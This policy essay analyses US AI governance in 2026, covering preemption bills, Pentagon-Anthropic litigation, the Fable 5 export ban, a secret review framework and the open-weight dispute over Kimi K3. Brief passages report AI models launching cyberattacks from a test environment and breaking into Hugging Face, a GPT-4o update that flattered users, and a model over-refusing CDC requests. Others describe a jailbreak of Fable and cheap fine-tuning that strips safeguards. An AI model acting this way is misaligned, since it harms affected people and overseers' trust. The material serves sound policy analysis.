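*AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, an article in the political magazine Compact, used his essay to criticise classical liberalism in general. It observes that classical liberals tell the state to leave industry alone because intervention leads to tyranny. But many people in the AI industry believe they are building something that could let one project dominate the world. They got the idea from Bostrom, who used the term "singleton" for a single decision-making agency at the global level.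 If they are right, leaving the companies alone could produce the tyranny that classical liberals want to avoid.

Ball replied that he does not consider a singleton likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which changed people's lives without their consent and eventually made the world better, though a reasonable person might have opposed it at the time. Compact's objection therefore barely weakens Ball's position. The objection is much harder to answer for someone who accepts step 1, that AI gives its controller a decisive advantage, and still wants the government to leave the leading companies alone.

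### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft law that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports.

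In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits, or incident reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover much the same subjects. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would accept federal control of catastrophic risks, but he objected to preempting the states for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said on a panel in December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers of the CCIA replied that inconsistent laws might lead small companies to withdraw from some states.

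The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power should trouble libertarians more than an audit. Ball's approach would favour writing it down and limiting it. But the Competitive Enterprise Institute's warning also applies, because companies would avoid some state paperwork in exchange for accepting a federal official who could shut down their most valuable project.

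### Leading the Future and the midterm elections

In August 2025, investors and executives launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, to support preemption with campaign money. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $125 million that year. Its strategist said in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* that its candidates understood "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". Public First, the main opposing group, supported candidates who wanted stricter oversight. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which reported them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

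| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost his Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future gained a reputation for punishing its opponents, though Public First had spent nearly twice as much on the race. But the victory also led OpenAI employees to protest, and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million.

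Leading the Future's 41 wins are weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites WIRED's finding that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. They included Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom it had supported with more than $4 million. Winning candidates did not always adopt the group's position either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

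The Republicans lost heavily in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' majority at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's act, both won House seats. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

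The poll also found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This is weaker evidence about preemption than it seems, because many people dislike data centres for raising their electricity bills. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted shortly before the election that voters still did not rank AI among their most important issues. The Democrats also won many races in which AI played little part. The result shows that money could not make the industry popular, but it does not show that voters had chosen between state and federal regulation.

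Leading the Future's spokesman took comfort in the Senate's rules, since "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes". The Democrats will have 56 votes, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. But a law that blocks state regulation also needs 60 votes, and without such a law the states can continue to regulate.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change. If Congress gave developers seven days to report a serious incident, a federal ceiling would replace both New York's 72-hour limit and California's 15-day limit. A floor would override only California's, since New York's is stricter than the federal limit. Cases would be harder for courts to decide when a state law was stricter on audits but looser on reporting.

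In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposes a federal floor: Congress would set minimum rules for existential safety, national security and harms that cross borders, and states could go further. He favours this approach because separate legislatures would try more ideas than one regulator. For libertarians who supported preemption, it would be worse than no federal law, because companies would face both the new federal powers and the stricter state laws.

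## Washington and Anthropic restrict access to the strongest models, 2026

While Congress argued about state laws, the Trump administration and Anthropic were deciding who could use the most capable models. The United States had no AI licensing law, so the administration relied on procurement rules, export controls and requests that companies were reluctant to refuse. Anthropic relied on its right to choose its customers.

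### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms of use forbade the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out these facts, which neither side disputes.

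Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. An official who can legally read one person's public posts could use AI to read everyone's. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could enforce its limits only through the contract.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would stop agencies and defence contractors from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it comply. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline,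 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, accused him of trying to "personally control the US Military", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War*. But Amodei, who was not elected, had accepted that military decisions belong to the elected government, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, of which Hegseth said there were many. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government punished Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Competition among laboratories therefore kept Anthropic from holding a veto over the Pentagon,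 but also made its refusal a weaker check on military power.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had invoked two procurement laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands, which left only its argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

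In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. The majority said the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

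The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings are mostly compatible. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it may not try to ruin Anthropic's other business as punishment. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

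Anthropic's supporters in that case were as mixed as Bernstein's had been in the 1990s. The Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, Dean Ball, 149 former judges, several technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed or joined briefs. Many libertarians saw the threat as coming from a government that punished a company for the terms on which it sold its product.

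### Mythos, Fable and the June ban

Anthropic itself imposed the first of the year's restrictions on a model. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the company gave the model only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before attackers had anything similar. It later released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards.

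At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off every foreign national from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

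The directive was an export control from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's statement says the government cited "national security authorities" but names no statute. The department normally relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which probably explains why the ban covered Anthropic's staff. The act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit panel had objected to letting officials restrict encryption at their own discretion without court review.

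Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The officials gave the company only spoken evidence. Anthropic said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that the model found a few minor ones that were already known. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same without a jailbreak.

This is an argument from marginal risk. If Anthropic was right, the ban prevented almost no harm, since anyone could use the other models. Outsiders could not check the claim because the government published no evidence, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. Anthropic also admitted that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually, but argued that it could watch for attacks and shut them down.

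Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, notes that Anthropic did not sign a July letter in which other companies used the same argument to defend open-weight models. Anthropic's position was less inconsistent than this suggests, since nobody can monitor or withdraw weights that people have downloaded.

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself by warning so often about its own technology. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* count in which 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI. The count shows that Anthropic warned more than OpenAI, but not that officials imposed the ban for that reason.

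Fable 5 became available again after long negotiations. Leicht's early August essay *Locked Down* says that to satisfy the administration, Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate the classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. No court ruled on the ban, and other companies had no published standard for what would have satisfied the officials.

In its statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was objecting to how the government had used this power, whereas a libertarian would object to the government having it at all.

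### A voluntary review

Ten days before the ban, Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for the following process:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, which designed the Clipper chip, consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
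3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days instead of 30, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify under the order's text.

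Every step is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the administration could not have created one without a law to support it, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt. But a company would have to sue first, and one that agrees to delay a release at the government's request has received no order to challenge.

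OpenAI agreed to such a request two weeks after the Fable ban. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI did not want "this kind of government access process" to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

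The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that these actions together amount to "de facto licensing". The description is fair, although two companies' experience is limited evidence and OpenAI's delay lasted only 12 days. OpenAI waited for permission it did not legally need, having just seen what the government could do to a competitor. An informal system also lacks the written criteria, deadlines and appeals of a good licensing law.

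The Center warns that a president could give his own party early access to a model and deny it to the other party, or hold back a model to help a company in which his family had invested. He could also secretly demand changes to a model's answers before letting the developer release it. These abuses are hypothetical, and the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided that the executive discloses the restriction and courts can review it.

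The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers truly voluntary testing. It points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had let a federal centre test their models before release since 2024. That arrangement worked without threats. Since the ban, it has been hard to tell whether a company that shares a model does so freely.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report citing Axios. The White House briefed technology companies on the final version on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies not at the meeting might have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read.

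By September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. As Stigler would have recognised, the framework can put a newcomer at a disadvantage without forbidding it anything, because a competitor that knows the rules can plan a launch around them.

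In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Lawfare analysis published on 13 October, Adam Conner found that the framework was still unpublished. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to American allies, whose citizens had lost access to Fable in a single evening. The administration has been more open about the voluntary accord on safety controls that six companies signed in September. It announced some of the accord's deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

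Officials have a good reason to keep the test secret, because a published test could show attackers what to look for and let developers train a model to pass. That reason does not apply to the whole framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

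*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three unnamed people, that the review policy would not apply to open-weight models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) describes a narrower exemption in the framework, which states that nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released". Under that wording, officials could still ask to examine an open model before its release. The administration was separately discussing possible limits on Chinese models.

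If the broader account is right, officials would review models that a developer can still withdraw but exempt open models, which it cannot. That makes sense only while open models are well behind the frontier. An American laboratory that published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos would severely test the exemption.

### Anthropic as gatekeeper

Anthropic had more power over its customers than over the Pentagon. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Anthropic says many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. The company kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks.

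Anthropic also had a policy that let it make some of the model's answers worse, without notice, for users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. It reversed the policy after researchers protested. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, describes the episode in his essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*.

Anthropic had reason to worry about users who distill its models, because a competitor can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without its safeguards. But openly refusing to answer would also have hindered them. A secretly weakened answer could mislead an honest researcher, who might publish a false result about what the model can do. Secretly weakening answers also makes the Washington appeals court's fear of hidden changes easier to understand, although Lin found no good reason to believe that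 Anthropic would sabotage the government's version of Claude.

Konwinski objects less to the policy's content than to who set it. "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make", he writes. A libertarian might answer that the decision was Anthropic's, since it owned the model and customers could go elsewhere. That answer is less convincing for a researcher who needs to study the strongest model, because few companies have anything comparable.

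Konwinski takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not want unlimited openness. He proposes a "research commons", in which scientists from many institutions would share large amounts of computing power and have access to the best models. It would need public and philanthropic money as well as help from companies. He concedes that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but thinks that having fewer resources might lead its researchers to methods those laboratories overlook. A commons would give outsiders the expertise to check a laboratory's claims. It would offer little protection against a government order, particularly if it depended on public money or on models that companies lent it.

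Jeremy Howard warned in a 2023 essay that licensing would leave a few insiders with the full models. In 2026, he suggested that a leading laboratory should restrict its own use of its best model for research while giving its competitors access. Anthropic's abandoned policy, by contrast, had made the model less useful to competitors.

A laboratory would find it harder to extend its lead by using its best model to build the next one if competitors had the same help with their research. But a company has little commercial reason to give away its advantage, and outsiders would need access to its internal records to check that it had kept its promise. The restriction could also leave it less time for safety work, the danger Bostrom saw in a close race. And if the model were good at cyberattacks, every competitor with access would give spies another organisation to break into.

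### The security reasons for restricting access

Officials had some evidence to justify their concern. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in 2026 that the models were quickly getting better at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. Leicht adds that Anthropic's models had launched attacks from inside the institute's test environment and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July.

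Restricting a model for a while can give defenders a head start. A bank that gets the model a month before criminals do can repair its software first. Trump's order builds on this idea by creating a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Davidson and colleagues had recommended much the same thing.

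A head start helps only those who receive it. The June ban denied Fable to Brazilian hospitals as well as Russian criminals, and because Anthropic disabled the model for everyone, American hospitals lost it too. Partners also gain a commercial advantage over companies that are not on the list, so whoever chooses the partners has something valuable to hand out.

### Leicht's case for dividing control

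Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the state will take control of frontier AI even if libertarians object. States have always tried to keep the most dangerous weapons to themselves, and he expects officials to find the laboratories' assurances unsatisfying, because a developer can say only that a jailbreak is unlikely or that copying a model would take time. Leicht thinks AI will be easier to control than encryption was, because it depends on data centres, chips and investors. He thinks a government could also use advanced AI to monitor anyone else who tried to build it, so the government's control might last.

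He calls his attitude "optimistic fatalism". He wants security measures that "don't only concentrate power, but distribute some of it". Intelligence agencies would share authority with civilian ones, the executive with the legislature, and the government with outside organisations. Dean Ball would give the state a narrow role for a similar purpose.

Leicht is more convincing about the government's motives than in his claim that it will inevitably succeed. He acknowledges that Washington often partly reverses its interventions. Fable returned, GPT-5.6 reached the public, and the August framework reportedly exempts open models. American control of chips and laboratories also does not give Washington control of weights that a foreign company has already published. But his fear of accidental concentration of power fits 2026 well. The NSA director ended up deciding which models are dangerous,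 under rules the public cannot read, and this did not require anyone to plan to rule through AI.

The effect of his remedy depends on who shares the power. Dividing AI oversight between the NSA and a civilian agency would have the same weakness as the Clipper chip's split keys, because both agencies would answer to the president. Requiring the legislature to renew the government's powers would be a better check, as would an outside auditor the president could not dismiss. Both would need a law, which Congress had not passed.

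### Who checked whom

The events of 2026 considerably strengthen step 3 of the opponents' argument, that nobody can reliably check the few who control AI. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only by accepting great harm. The government could discipline the company almost at once, but six months passed before Lin's final ruling in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had no effective defence against the June directive, so it complied the same evening and negotiated.

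"Nobody" is too strong, because Lin ruled against the president, researchers made Anthropic withdraw its policy on competitors, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Those checks worked where people knew what had happened and had somewhere to take their complaint. The August framework gives people little information and few places to complain, which makes its secrecy a greater danger than the 30-day review.

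The officials who restricted Fable acted without a licensing law, so opponents of licensing cannot blame one for any of this. A well-drafted statute would have given Anthropic more protection than it had. A libertarian can reply that officials who exceed their present powers would exceed new ones too. But the two court cases depended on limits that Congress had written into procurement law as well as on the Constitution, and Anthropic won one of them.

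The best evidence for open weights is that Fable's customers lost access on 12 June, while anyone running a downloaded model could keep using it, whatever the Commerce Department or Anthropic decided. But if Fable had been open and the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, nobody could have switched the model off.

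## Kimi K3 and the dispute over open-weight models, 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off users' access to Claude Fable 5 in a single evening. A month later the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that cost much less to use than the best American models and, by many accounts, was nearly as good. American officials could not switch it off, so they discussed how to keep American companies from using it.

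### The alarm in Washington

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had built a system to covertly distill American models on a large scale. He also said it had obtained servers with Nvidia's latest chips and used additional computing power in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House's account, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides* reports that officials said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's most powerful model, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

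Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open models for at least a year. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, relaying what unnamed sources told Axios, describes four earlier ideas:

- The Commerce Department would put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office would issue a warning about the laboratories.
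- An executive order would let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted legal responsibility for failures.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over supply chains against the models.

Colleagues who feared slowing innovation had stopped these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left the government. The executive order would have come close to a ban, because nobody can honestly guarantee that a large model is secure. A place on the Entity List would probably have affected American users less. The Chinese developer Zhipu was already on the list, and Hugging Face was using one of Zhipu's models that month.

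On 22 July, 179 start-ups asked the administration not to block foreign models, saying that a block would "entrench incumbents, and function as a tax on intelligence". David Sacks, Trump's former AI policy chief, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and accused the largest developers of closed models of wanting the government to remove their competition.

### The letter and Amodei's reply

Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, signed an open letter to American policymakers (NVIDIA, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). By 3 August, more than 270 had signed, including OpenAI and Google, according to the updated list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Its chief executive, Dario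 Amodei, published his reply three days after the letter (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

| Question | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Open weights create rivals in models, cloud services and applications | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| Customer control | Customers can keep their data, adapt a model and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
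| Safety through inspection | Many outsiders can find faults and develop safeguards | Doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
| Defenders' access | Defenders need models comparable to those attackers use | Thinks wide access may well help attackers more |
| Distillation | A normal technique; targeted laws and contracts should deal with abuse | Accepts targeted measures, and wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale" operations |
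| Mandatory testing | Favours evaluation, but proposes no requirement | Wants it for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed |

The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them after release. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says the company has never asked for a ban. He thinks barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because those he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

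His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the worst case may be a model that a laboratory secretly trains for the Chinese army. His remedy is to stop China from obtaining advanced chips. His second concern is that criminals and terrorists will misuse open models.

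The signatories and Amodei disagree most sharply about timing. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is close to Adam Thierer's rule that whoever wants a restriction must justify it. Amodei wants developers to find out whether a model could cause harm before they release it. The signatories' approach can work for a closed model, but with an open model, it is too late to help once the harm has been demonstrated.

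But Amodei leaves open how a mandatory test would be enforced. It would mean little unless somebody could stop the release of a model that fails. Axios notes that Anthropic has proposed a regulator, modelled on the aviation authority, to screen advanced models. That would amount to licensing frontier models, with the dangers of capture and abuse that opponents of licensing describe. Amodei also concedes that the tests would have to be global and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to them. Otherwise, an American test would bind American open-weight developers but leave Moonshot free to publish its models. The administration's own review is no substitute, since its August framework reportedly exempts open models.

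### Competition and control in practice

The evidence on price supports the letter. In August, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. These figures come from *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), which adds that billing records miss companies that run models on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so they may favour cheap models more than most buyers do.

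Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, estimates that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn only about 4 per cent of the revenue. If closed models account for the rest, they earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of work. Some of that difference reflects harder tasks, but some must be the saving that attracts start-ups to open models.

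Open-weight models provide real competition, and a ban would have ended much of it. But this competition limits the closed laboratories' prices more than their power. Those laboratories still collect nearly all the revenue, which pays for their next models, and a cheap rival does not restrain how they use their strongest systems internally.

Open-weight models give customers control. Airbnb told congressional investigators that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones offered "full flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. Neither the Commerce Department nor Moonshot can take back a copy that a company has downloaded.

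Kimi K3's weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes if each parameter takes up half a byte, a common degree of compression. Anyone running a copy would need at least eighteen graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. Most companies will therefore rent the model from a cloud provider, as Airbnb does with its Chinese models. A government can then pressure the provider, as the proposed executive order on hosting would have done.

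Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, points to another limit in the software between a model and its user. This software, often called a harness, controls what the model may read, remember and do. A company that can replace its model in a day may still be unable to leave the harness that holds two years of its records. He advises developers to store those records in a portable form and keep a second model ready. His argument also counts against his own side's slogan, because open weights inside a closed harness leave the customer nearly as dependent as before.

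### Marginal risk and its limits

Whether Kimi K3 was dangerous enough to restrict depends on what it added to the dangers people already faced. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave this idea of marginal risk its best-known form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone who claims that open models increase a danger to do six things:

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
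2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Produce evidence of what open models add to that risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

They found that the studies of the time rarely did all of this. For instance, a researcher might show that a chatbot could explain how to grow a pathogen, but not check whether a search engine explained it just as well. The criticism was fair in early 2024, and it removed the basis for much of the alarm about the models then available.

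The method works less well for a long series of releases. Suppose each new open model makes an attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the last one did. No single release would be a disaster, but after ten releases the attack would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. The result also depends on the baseline. An open model adds little risk compared with an equally capable closed one only if attackers can also get past the closed model's safeguards and avoid its developer's attention.

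### Removing safeguards

The letter's claim about inspection is partly right. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. Some studies of a model's inner workings are impossible without its weights.

The same access lets anyone remove a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

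Safety training can also be removed from closed models. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own paid fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than 20 cents. He concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness and may push users towards unsupervised providers. However, OpenAI can inspect the examples its customers submit, refuse the job or close the service, whereas a developer has no such control over a model once someone has downloaded it.

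Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same for its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Krikorian replies that a laboratory can revoke access only for its own customers, and that dangerous people "were never customers". The second claim is often wrong, because many attackers do use closed commercial models, as Ramez Naam acknowledges. Krikorian is right that revoking access is useless against someone who has downloaded Kimi K3, but that supports caution before publishing the next model as much as it supports giving up on control.

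### Safer ways to publish

The most promising way for developers to make an open release less dangerous is to keep harmful material out of the training data, because it is harder for users to add knowledge a model never had than to remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues describe a method that filtered the data using less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has considerably reduced some models' knowledge of biological weapons. But a version of it did not work when researchers tried it on gpt-oss, and nobody yet knows how much filtering the largest models would need.

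A developer can also train a model to resist tampering, or offer it through a service for a few months before publishing the weights. The trial reveals unexpected uses while the developer can still withhold the weights. None of these methods is guaranteed to work. Casper and colleagues say that a user with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive.

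*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes using evidence to determine how openly to release each model, with wider release for models whose risks the developer has shown it can manage. Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI, has accepted part of this reasoning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the company wrote with the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends that open developers set lower danger thresholds than closed ones because they can't add controls after release. The framework is not binding, but in it a leading Chinese laboratory endorses the principle that openness calls for more caution before release, which the American letter omits.

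Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models need so much computing power and skill that the main risk comes from well-resourced attackers. This makes lone terrorists less of a worry, but it also weakens the case for open weights as a check on the powerful, since ordinary people can't run Kimi K3 at home either.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by counting the months until an open model matches a closed model's score. According to Özcan and colleagues, the research organisation Epoch AI found in 2024 that open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By late 2025 Epoch put the average on its index at about three months, and the UK AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee that China was about seven months behind the United States. His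 figure compares countries, but it describes nearly the same gap because the leading open models are Chinese.

A model trained on another model's answers may match it on familiar tests but do worse on unfamiliar work, so benchmarks can overstate how close the two are in ability.

The House committee describes a case in which the gap was short for a dangerous capability. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee does not name the developer, which may compete with Zhipu. The government's standards institute, NIST, called the model the most capable open-weight model in cyber operations so far, but that ranks it only against other open models.

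If the report is accurate, selected defenders gained about five months because Anthropic gave them Mythos first. That time is useful for repairing software but far too short for replacing old equipment in a hospital or water system.

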